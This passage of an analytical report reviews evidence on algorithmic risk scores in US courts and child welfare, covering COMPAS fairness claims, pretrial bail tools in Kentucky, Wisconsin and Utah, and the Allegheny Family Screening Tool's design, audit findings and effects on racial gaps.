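Their causal model assumes that, given a person's circumstances and score, race itself does not affect the time to a new arrest. This is reasonable for offending but doubtful for arrests, which also depend on the police. The data cannot separate the effect of policing from that of hardship after release. The gap also need not come from anything that happened after release. A rough score misses some predictors of arrest, and if those are more common in one group, that group will have more arrests at the same score.

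### Does a fairer model have to be less accurate?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) conclude in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that race causes higher COMPAS scores, that common models amplify racial bias in their data, and that fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy for the outcome that matters.

To estimate how being Black affected the score, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared Black defendants with everyone else in three ways: reweighting the groups to make them similar, matching similar individuals, and using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates an effect within groups of similar people. They estimated that being Black raised scores by 12 to 19 percent. These methods can show causation only if the data cover everything that both differs by race and affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic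 status and location. But their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status, language and custody status, and not prior arrests or convictions, the charge, income or home neighbourhood.

The estimate may therefore reflect longer criminal records among Black defendants. Past policing shapes those records, so their effect should arguably count as part of the effect of race. But the estimate cannot show that COMPAS gives Black defendants higher scores than others with the same record. The regressions by ProPublica and Chouldechova are better evidence on that point because they controlled for prior offences.

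Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested for bias amplification by training a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to be classed as high-risk in the original scores and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the model learned to reproduce COMPAS's scores, not to predict arrests, so the result shows that an imitation of COMPAS can be more unequal than COMPAS, not that COMPAS exaggerates the bias in arrest records.

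Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can by itself amplify a difference between groups. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have high scores, and a model has no other information about them, its most accurate prediction is "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second. This is a risk wherever a model makes yes-or-no decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, in which a model trained on lenders' past mortgage decisions increased the racial bias in those decisions by over 13 percent.

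They then constrained their models in two ways. One constraint required equal shares of Black people and others to be flagged, and the other required equal error rates in reproducing the COMPAS classes. They compared the predictions with later reoffending records for 1,244 people. The paper defines a "positive" prediction inconsistently, but the counts make sense only if it means low risk. Read that way, they give these totals:

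| | Wrongly flagged | New arrest but not flagged | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before requiring equal flag rates | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| After | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Before requiring equal error rates | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| After | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The model with equal flag rates achieved them by flagging almost nobody (23 people). Labelling everyone low risk would have been correct 65 percent of the time, so this model had little predictive value left.

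Requiring equal error rates hardly lowered the share of correct predictions, which gives their argument more support. But that share treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more who were arrested again. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. With those weights, the constraint made the predictions worse.

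Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that new arrests are the wrong measure of accuracy. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a change to a model can make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. The logic is sound, and the healthcare example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows that a change to a model can work this way. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no measure of offending, so they don't demonstrate this result. It holds only if the constraint's correction is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

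Bias in arrests also depends on the crime. They say courts mainly want to predict violence, but their clearest evidence of biased arrests concerns drugs. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite pattern in arrests for violence, so lowering Black defendants' scores could make predictions of violence worse.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also write that courts would disadvantage minorities less without such a system. They cannot test that claim because their data contain no decisions by judges working without COMPAS.

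## Did giving judges risk scores narrow the racial gap in bail?

There is little evidence that judges given risk scores treat Black and white defendants more equally. A Kentucky reform built around a score helped white defendants more than Black defendants, and a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Wisconsin found no change in racial fairness. Simulations had predicted much larger improvements, partly because they don't account for judges overriding the recommendations.

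### What the simulation promised

The best-known simulation is a 2018 study of New York City bail cases by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a model to predict misconduct before trial, then estimated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the model could have cut "crime" (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without adding to crime. Either way, it could also have reduced racial disparities.

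The model could improve on the judges' decisions because the judges were inconsistent. They released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the range of risk, instead of starting with the riskiest. The current charge also swayed judges, who released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

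The results depend on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from defendants whom more lenient judges released, and tried a range of assumptions for those whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They also assumed that judges want only to prevent misconduct, which is more plausible for bail than for sentencing because the law limits what bail judges may consider. The gains held up when the researchers allowed for judges who also cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

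Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same cases with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a model in the cases where they made such mistakes improved decisions. Replacing them in every case had mixed results, depending on how much weight a policymaker gives to each kind of error.

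Whether a simulation shows a racial benefit also depends on the model used. Arnold and colleagues' model, also built on New York cases, would have widened the racial gap between equally risky defendants.

### Kentucky's points table

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants since 1976. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, sets out the version that courts used from March 2011 until mid-2013:

| Circumstance | Points |
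|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Past conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or a past failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
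| Past failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 |
| Past conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 to 24 is high. A person scores 13, which is moderate risk, if they were arrested while another case was pending and have a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and no settled address. Having no verified means of support adds one point and makes them high risk.

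At first, a court officer could tell the judge the risk level over the phone, with no advice on how to use it. In June 2011 a state law required judges to consider the level. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

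This standard was much more lenient than the one judges had been using. About 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but before the law, judges had set no money bail in only 32 percent of cases.

The recommendation was also almost the same for both races. *Race & Pretrial Risk Assessment* reports Kentucky risk levels for 9,236 Black and 36,886 white defendants, and 92 percent of each group scored low or moderate. If judges had always followed the recommendation, they could have set money bail for only the other 8 percent of each group, so the racial gap in money bail could not have exceeded about 8 percentage points.

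### Who gained from the Kentucky reform?

Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that white defendants gained more from risk scores than Black defendants did, mainly because judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, changed their practice more than judges in urban counties. After accounting for these regional differences, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

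A gap can open this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, an urban county has 500 of each, and judges in both counties set no money bail for 30 percent of each group. After a reform, that rate rises to 50 percent in the rural county and 35 percent in the urban one, for both races. Across the two counties, 45 percent of white defendants then avoid money bail, compared with 38 percent of Black defendants.

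But in a 2019 study, Albright found that Kentucky's judges were more likely to override the release recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson, quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, says judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. Albright's and Stevenson's findings can both be right, since Albright looked at the initial bail decision and Stevenson's result is about who stayed in jail.

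The reform's initial gain also faded, and more than half of it was gone by 2016, according to Criminal Legal News. In 2013, Kentucky became the first state to pilot the PSA. The Intercept (2020) reported that the change of tool had no effect on how many people judges released or on racial disparities.

### Why a recommendation changes decisions

The 2011 law added a recommendation to a risk score that judges could already see, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effects of the two, using about 131,000 cases. If a recommendation only gives judges information about risk, adding one should have changed nothing, because they already had the risk level. But a recommendation may also protect judges from blame. When a released defendant commits a crime, the release looks like a mistake, while nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would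 have behaved well. After the law, a judge who released someone could point to the legislature's advice.

Albright compared cases just either side of the cut-off. After the law, cases with a risk score of 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than cases with a score of 14. Part of that gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high" and from differences in criminal record. Both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the effect of the recommendation. Since 16 percent of cases with a score of 14 avoided money bail, that is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

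Even this figure may be too high, because some judges may not have asked about the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright estimated that judges used the level in about 80 percent of cases before the law. With that correction, the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent.

This is strong evidence that advice alone can change what judges do. It provides little information about race, because the estimates pool all defendants and use race only as a control. But it suggests that the choice of cut-off matters as much as the score. Kentucky would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match judges' existing practice. Lawmakers chose a cut-off of 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail.

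Kentucky also tried releasing some low-level arrestees automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that this programme cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and any effect on new arrests was too small to distinguish from zero.

### The Wisconsin trial

In before-and-after comparisons like Kentucky's, other changes can look like the effect of a tool. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised field trial of the PSA from 2017 to 2019, partly out of concern about racial disparities. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether a judge received the PSA. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Judges mainly chose between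 cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go without paying anything.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Judges' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when they saw it and 69.9 percent of the time when they did not, so seeing it changed few decisions.

Randomisation also helps with selective labels. Let q be the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. In each half, the share of defendants who get cash bail unnecessarily is q minus the share who get a signature bond and behave well. Subtracting one half from the other removes q:

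change in unnecessary cash bail = (signature bond and good behaviour, without the PSA) − (signature bond and good behaviour, with the PSA)

The court can observe both terms on the right. If they were 50 and 52 percent, for example, the PSA would have spared 2 percent of defendants unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' errors, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held across racial groups.

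The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Judges responded somewhat to the scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. But overall, 28 percent of defendants whose judges had the PSA were accused of new crimes, compared with 27 percent of the others.

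Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations: the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, and bail itself deterred few people. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5 percent of defendants, such as those who would misbehave on a signature bond but not with low cash bail. The weak deterrent effect could explain why crime did not fall, but not why racial fairness did not improve, since judges can set bail more equally whether or not it deters anyone.

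A null result does not rule out a modest effect. In a sample of 1,891, a simple comparison could miss a change of nearly 8 percentage points in the racial gap in cash bail, even if the sample were split evenly between two racial groups.

### A second trial, in Utah

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a larger trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first decision from a file, without a hearing. The figures below, calculated from the counts in the two papers, are percentages of all cases:

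| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64 | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75 | 74 | 18 | 24 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 70 | 76 | 42 | 48 |

In both Dane County and Utah, seeing the tool's recommendation made judges about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Dane County's judges were already more lenient than the tool, and their overall use of cash bail barely changed. Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool, and the recommendations made them somewhat more lenient. Still, in 46 percent of all cases, they required cash bail although the tool had recommended release.

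These Utah figures combine defendants of all races, so they cannot show whether the racial gap changed. A tool that makes judges more lenient on average could narrow the gap or, as in Kentucky, widen it.

### Which judges should override?

A judge who overrides a risk score may have information the tool lacks, or may be reintroducing the biases the tool was supposed to remove. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial tool.

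Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 misbehave. Releasing the 70 with the lowest risk scores would have led to 12 cases of misconduct. The number released is the same either way, so the judge's overrides account for the 2 extra cases. Angelova and colleagues used other judges' decisions to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

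One study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. For nearly 70 percent of judges, overrides were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that the less accurate judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These judges were therefore not accepting more misconduct in return for more equal treatment, which might have justified their overrides. The more accurate judges generally narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

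The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information the tool lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The survey evidence is only suggestive because the study covered just 62 judges.

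Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood and found that the PSA on its own would have made more errors than the judges. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for the judges. Both findings can be true, because a tool can rank people reasonably well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

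Differences between judges also affect the racial gap. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. These judges also released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom followed the recommendations, with no difference in reoffending.

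This is the most encouraging evidence that recommendations could narrow the gap. Some of the effect may come from releasing more people, since the gap in detention has to shrink as the number of detained people approaches zero. Defendants benefit either way, but the result doesn't prove that these judges are less biased when they do order detention.

### Evidence from sentencing and the laboratory

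Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from the recommendations. When they did, Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences. The score's influence faded, much as that of Kentucky's reform did. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the advice would have put fewer people in prison and shortened sentences, but slightly increased reoffending.

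Not all of these overrides were mistakes about risk. Judges also went easier on some offenders because of their age, which predicts reoffending but can make a person less blameworthy. Judges may properly consider blame in sentencing but not in bail, where they are supposed to consider only what a defendant might do before trial. An override that looks like a mistake in bail could therefore be reasonable in sentencing.

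In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, people recruited online predicted defendants' risk with or without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that those who saw the score predicted risk better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. They also could not tell how accurate they or the score were. Seeing the score raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were not judges and had nothing at stake in a real courtroom, but the pattern resembles what Albright found among Kentucky judges.

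### Where the tools stand now

American courts still use these scores widely. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that most courts use them, and Imai and colleagues count dozens of jurisdictions using the PSA. An earlier database, described in The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*, showed them in use in about a third of counties.

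Some reform groups that once saw the tools as a replacement for money bail have changed their minds. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted them, withdrew its support in 2020. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) trace such reversals to fears that the tools were increasing detention and worsening racial disparities. Other critics object to judging people by group statistics at all, and one told The Intercept that the predictions "rob people of their individual stories".

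The evidence that risk scores generally increase detention is weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that examined 22 studies and linked the tools to lower incarceration, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A later review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affect racial groups differently, but also few good studies. Critics have a stronger case that the tools have not delivered the fairness their supporters promised.

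Judges' freedom to override release recommendations is contested. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from them up to 66 percent of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. A federal judge found that the county's cash-bail system violated defendants' right to due process, partly because individual decisions were arbitrary in practice.

New York City redesigned its tool, and one goal was to reduce racial disparities. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* describes an analysis of more than 1.6 million cases to find the best predictors of court appearance. The designers also tried to present the results so that judges would use them. The Appeal reports that few of the counties using these tools check their effects, so most cannot tell whether such efforts work.

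## What does a child-neglect risk score measure, and does it reach the dependency court?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report of neglect, so its score forecasts an official decision that depends only partly on what parents do. County staff use the score when deciding which reports to investigate, but the county withholds it from the people involved in any later dependency case, in which a court decides whether a child needs the state's protection. The score can still affect who ends up in court, because removals usually follow an investigation.

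### From the hotline to the courtroom

Before running the tool on a hotline report, the call screener checks who lives in the household and looks up their names in the county's records. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out what follows in an April 2024 research summary:

| Stage | Who decides | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Call screener and supervisor | They see a score or a risk label |
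| Investigation | Caseworker | Hidden from the caseworker |
| Opening a case or seeking removal | Caseworkers and supervisors | Hidden from caseworkers |
| Dependency case | Family court judge | Hidden from parents and their lawyers |

If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the report gets a low-risk label and the software defaults to dismissing it. In all other cases the screener sees the number without a recommendation. A report about a family with a baby therefore can't get the low-risk label, whatever the family's record.

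Supervisors can override either default. In an early study that the county cites, they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

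### Why the tool predicts removal

The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. The first version predicted both whether a child would be reported again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county dropped the prediction of another report from later versions because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Anyone can make a report, and some reports are false. Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press story from 2023, gives the example of Charity Chandler-Cole, who sits on Los Angeles County's commission for children. Social workers once came to her home because someone had reported that a grand piano was thrown at a nephew living there, though the family did not own a piano.

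Removal is a better sign of danger, because a caseworker has to find a serious problem and a judge has to agree. The county describes its target as safety issues serious enough for a judge to order removal, but the model's data contain only the order. If a judge removes a child by mistake, a high score for that child counts as correct. A child in danger counts as safe if nobody notices the danger. The model also learns any racial difference in how readily officials remove children at the same level of risk, such as the one Baron and colleagues found in Michigan.

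The 1-to-20 score is also easy to misread because it shows a child's rank, not the chance of removal itself. The tool ranks children by their estimated chance of removal and divides the ranking into 20 equal bands, which are based on the 2010–2014 reports. A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance is in the top 5 percent. Fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit.

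### Why some families have longer files

The developers chose from about 800 variables covering earlier reports and agency contact, the county jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, birth records, and mental health and addiction services. The fitting method gives the least useful variables a weight of zero, and the selection has changed between versions. A cut-off for choosing inputs can determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affects the score. In a 2017 report, the developers called one such cut-off "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error.

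These records come from public agencies, so they contain the most information about people who depend on public services. A parent who is treated for depression at a public clinic appears in the county's behavioural-health data, while one who sees a private therapist probably does not. Because the input records the use of a service, getting help can raise a parent's score, but leaving the illness untreated does not.

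Some inputs, which the auditors call "ever-in" variables, permanently record whether a person has ever been in the county jail, been on juvenile probation or qualified for a benefit programme. A parent who spent a night in jail at 19, on a charge that prosecutors later dropped, still has the jail flag at 40 and cannot remove it.

The auditors counted how many of the reported households had such flags. Like the county, they classified a household as Black if the records listed at least one person in it as Black.

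| Share of households with the flag | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Any public-benefits flag | 97% | 80% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

Some of these records may indicate danger to a child. A recent jail term for violence would concern any screener. But the jail flag is the same for that term as for the dropped charge.

### What the auditors changed

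The county gave the auditors the model's weights, three months of scores from early 2021, and anonymised records close to those used to build the tool's second version, which it had introduced in December 2018. The auditors tested the version in use in 2021. The county has since replaced it, but they believe that several of its design choices remain.

One choice was to give each household a single result based on its highest-scoring child. In the auditors' example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the youngest, who has a low score, but the whole family goes into the high-risk protocol because of the oldest child's score.

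When the auditors scored children individually, Black and other children were about equally common at every score except 1 and 20. When they used one result per household, 33 percent of Black households were high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

Using the highest score among a family's children affects large families more. If each child independently had a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, 15 percent of families with one child would reach that level, compared with 39 percent of families with three. The real increase is smaller because siblings share parents and records. Among households with five or more children on the report, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others.

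One reason to look at the whole household is that a visit might protect an older child whom the caller did not mention. The county already assessed every child on a report before it had the tool. But the developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy child by child. When the auditors tested the tool as screeners use it, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial differences in performance.

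The auditors also retrained the model without some of its inputs. The full model had an AUC of 0.739, where AUC measures how well a score ranks people. Without juvenile probation records it was 0.737, and without the ever-in variables it was also 0.737. Removing both sets and the behavioural-health data lowered it by less than 0.01, so these inputs added little by the county's own measure of accuracy.

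Removing the ever-in variables also did little for racial equality. The gap between large Black households and other large households fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, probably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information, which would also explain why accuracy hardly changed. Families with the flags benefited more noticeably. Among families with a probation record, dropping the juvenile probation data cut the share labelled high-risk by more than 10 percent.

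### Disability as a risk factor

Three inputs in the audited version came from behavioural-health records: whether the child had any history in the database, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how long ago a parent had last used the services. The auditors found that, among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had a history scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to 18 and change the default to an investigation.

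Many of the conditions behind these records count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Using the records as inputs is closer to disparate treatment than using a postcode that correlates with race. Robyn Powell, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, argues that the ADA forbids public agencies from using such screening criteria. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replied that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use.

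The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county did defend its use of disability data in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023), saying that the data were "predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support. It also said it had sometimes removed such data when updating the tool.

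This reply does not settle the matter, because the outcome being predicted is removal. Traci LaLiberte, a researcher on disability and child welfare, told the Associated Press that there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children more often, although child-protection agencies deal with them disproportionately. According to a 2012 federal report, parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. If agencies remove these parents' children too readily, disability will predict removal whether or not it predicts harm. Testing whether it predicts harm would require an outcome that officials do not decide, such as a child's injuries.

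The county also argues more broadly that the alternatives are worse. An ethics review it commissioned found the tool appropriate mainly because it was more accurate than the other options, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The 2024 summary, which does not discuss the audit, says that before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. If "risk" here means the model's own estimate, those figures show that screeners disagreed with the model, but not necessarily that they were wrong.

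In a more useful comparison from California, researchers took the 7 percent of children whom a similar model rated riskiest and a group of the same size picked by the checklist that caseworkers already used. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the checklist's group. Caseworkers also confirmed abuse more often in the model's group (33.0 versus 12.8 percent). The model was better at predicting what the agency would do and find, but both outcomes depend on officials' judgment.

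### The Hackney family

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, took their baby daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital in October 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. Doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what happened next, based largely on the couple's lawsuit.

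On 10 November the county received a report from the state's child-abuse hotline that the parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the baby needed feeding more often. A caseworker began an investigation five days later and noted that the baby was fed two or three times a day. The family says it was six to nine times, because several relatives took turns. On 17 November a supervisor applied for emergency custody, and the next day the agency took the baby into foster care. Doctors later found that the girl had a disorder affecting her sense of taste. The father's lawyer, Robin Frank, said in 2023 that she was still struggling to eat in foster care.

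The tool's part in this is unclear. Frank told the ABA Journal that when the parents asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If the caseworker did know that, it contradicts the county's claim that no caseworker ever sees the score. But the remark is known only through the family's lawyers, and the county has not disclosed a score. The hotline report also mentioned the parents' disabilities, so officials could have learned of them without an algorithm. If the lawsuit's account is right, the case is stronger evidence of bias among the people involved than of bias in the tool.

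In January 2024 a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent home for the girl with her foster parents, who later received legal custody. The Hackneys sued the following month. WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, reported that on 31 March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit against the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. The claims can go forward, but the judge did not decide whether they are true.

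Parents may have little chance to raise discrimination in custody proceedings. *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026) lists Pennsylvania among the states whose courts do not accept the ADA as a defence when an agency seeks to end parental rights.

Ho and Burke reported in January 2023 that civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department had urged people to file formal complaints about the tool's effect on disabled families. Frank filed one for the Hackneys and says the department opened an investigation that February. The department declined to comment. In April 2026, NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, wrote on its blog that it did not know whether the investigation was still going on and doubted that it was (NCCPR 2026).

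### Who may see a score

Screeners see the result but not the values behind it. In one set of interviews that the county summarises, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. Parents, their lawyers and the investigating caseworker cannot see the score, so presumably neither side in a dependency case has one to show the judge.

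A good reason to keep the score from judges and investigators is that they may take a 20 as near-proof of danger, although most children with that score stay at home. That reason does not apply to a parent's lawyer, who could use the score and its inputs to find an outdated or mistaken record. The auditors point out that Colorado's benefits database, which supplies data to a similar tool there, has had systematic errors for decades.

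A score the judge never sees can still affect a case by starting an investigation. A caseworker who visits may find an empty fridge, or misunderstand an answer about feeding, and the judge will weigh that evidence without knowing what prompted the visit. The visit also adds to the family's history with the agency, which can raise its score if anyone calls again. Putnam-Hornstein said in 2021 that the share of reports the county investigated had stayed flat since it introduced the tool, so the tool's main effect is on which families get a visit.

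Larimer County in Colorado planned to be more open. While the county was testing a similar tool in 2022, a manager said that keeping scores from families would be unethical (Ho and Burke, 2022, *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*). But a county spokeswoman later said that Larimer did not have the tool's variables and weights, which were in the developers' code. A family might therefore learn its score from an agency that could not explain it. In 2023 an ACLU lawyer who studies these systems knew of no agency that told parents or their lawyers the score.

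### Which agencies use such tools

By 2021, child-welfare agencies in at least 26 states had considered predictive tools, and agencies in at least 11 were using them, according to the ACLU. Illinois dropped its tool. California abandoned a statewide proposal in 2019 after examining its possible effects on racial equity. Oregon stopped using its tool in 2022 over similar concerns. Its model used the child's race as an input, along with a correction meant to offset racial bias.

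According to Allegheny County's 2024 summary, Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) use similar tools. After Los Angeles residents raised concerns about racial bias, the developers left criminal history and postcodes out of that county's model. They kept both in Allegheny County's model, so the two models could count different records for the same parent.

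Agencies are also trying algorithms at other stages. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana has begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to match foster children with families. The system would choose homes for children already in care, so it would not score parents for neglect.

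## Did scoring calls about child neglect widen or narrow racial gaps?

In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations of neglect narrowed after screeners began using a risk score, mainly among the families with the highest scores. A randomised trial in Colorado also suggests a narrowing, but it included few Black children. If Allegheny's tool had made the decisions alone, however, the gap would have been wider than the one the county's workers produced.

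### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports that the county received between January 2010 and September 2019. They counted a report as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black child. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white reports was 10.9 percentage points before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, and it fell by 3.3 points, or about 31 percent, afterward. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children, the gap started at 6.4 points and fell by 3.1.

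Comparing the racial gap before and after the tool was introduced removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' investigation rates equally, such as a busier hotline. But the comparison isolates the tool's effect only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool (the parallel-trends assumption). A separate county campaign against racial bias in 2016 would violate this assumption. The opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities, could also violate it, as could a 2014 state law that widened the definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it.

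The researchers adjusted for the type of allegation, the type of reporter and any mention of drugs or alcohol, and found no consistent trend in the gap before the tool came into use. Their quarterly estimates are noisy, but the yearly ones show a sharp drop in the gap when the tool came into use, after which the overall gap widened again.

The reduction lasted among the highest-scoring families, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. These are mostly the families for whom the software defaults to an investigation. This pattern makes other explanations somewhat less likely, since another cause would also have had to affect mainly high-scoring families. It also suggests that the default caused much of the reduction.

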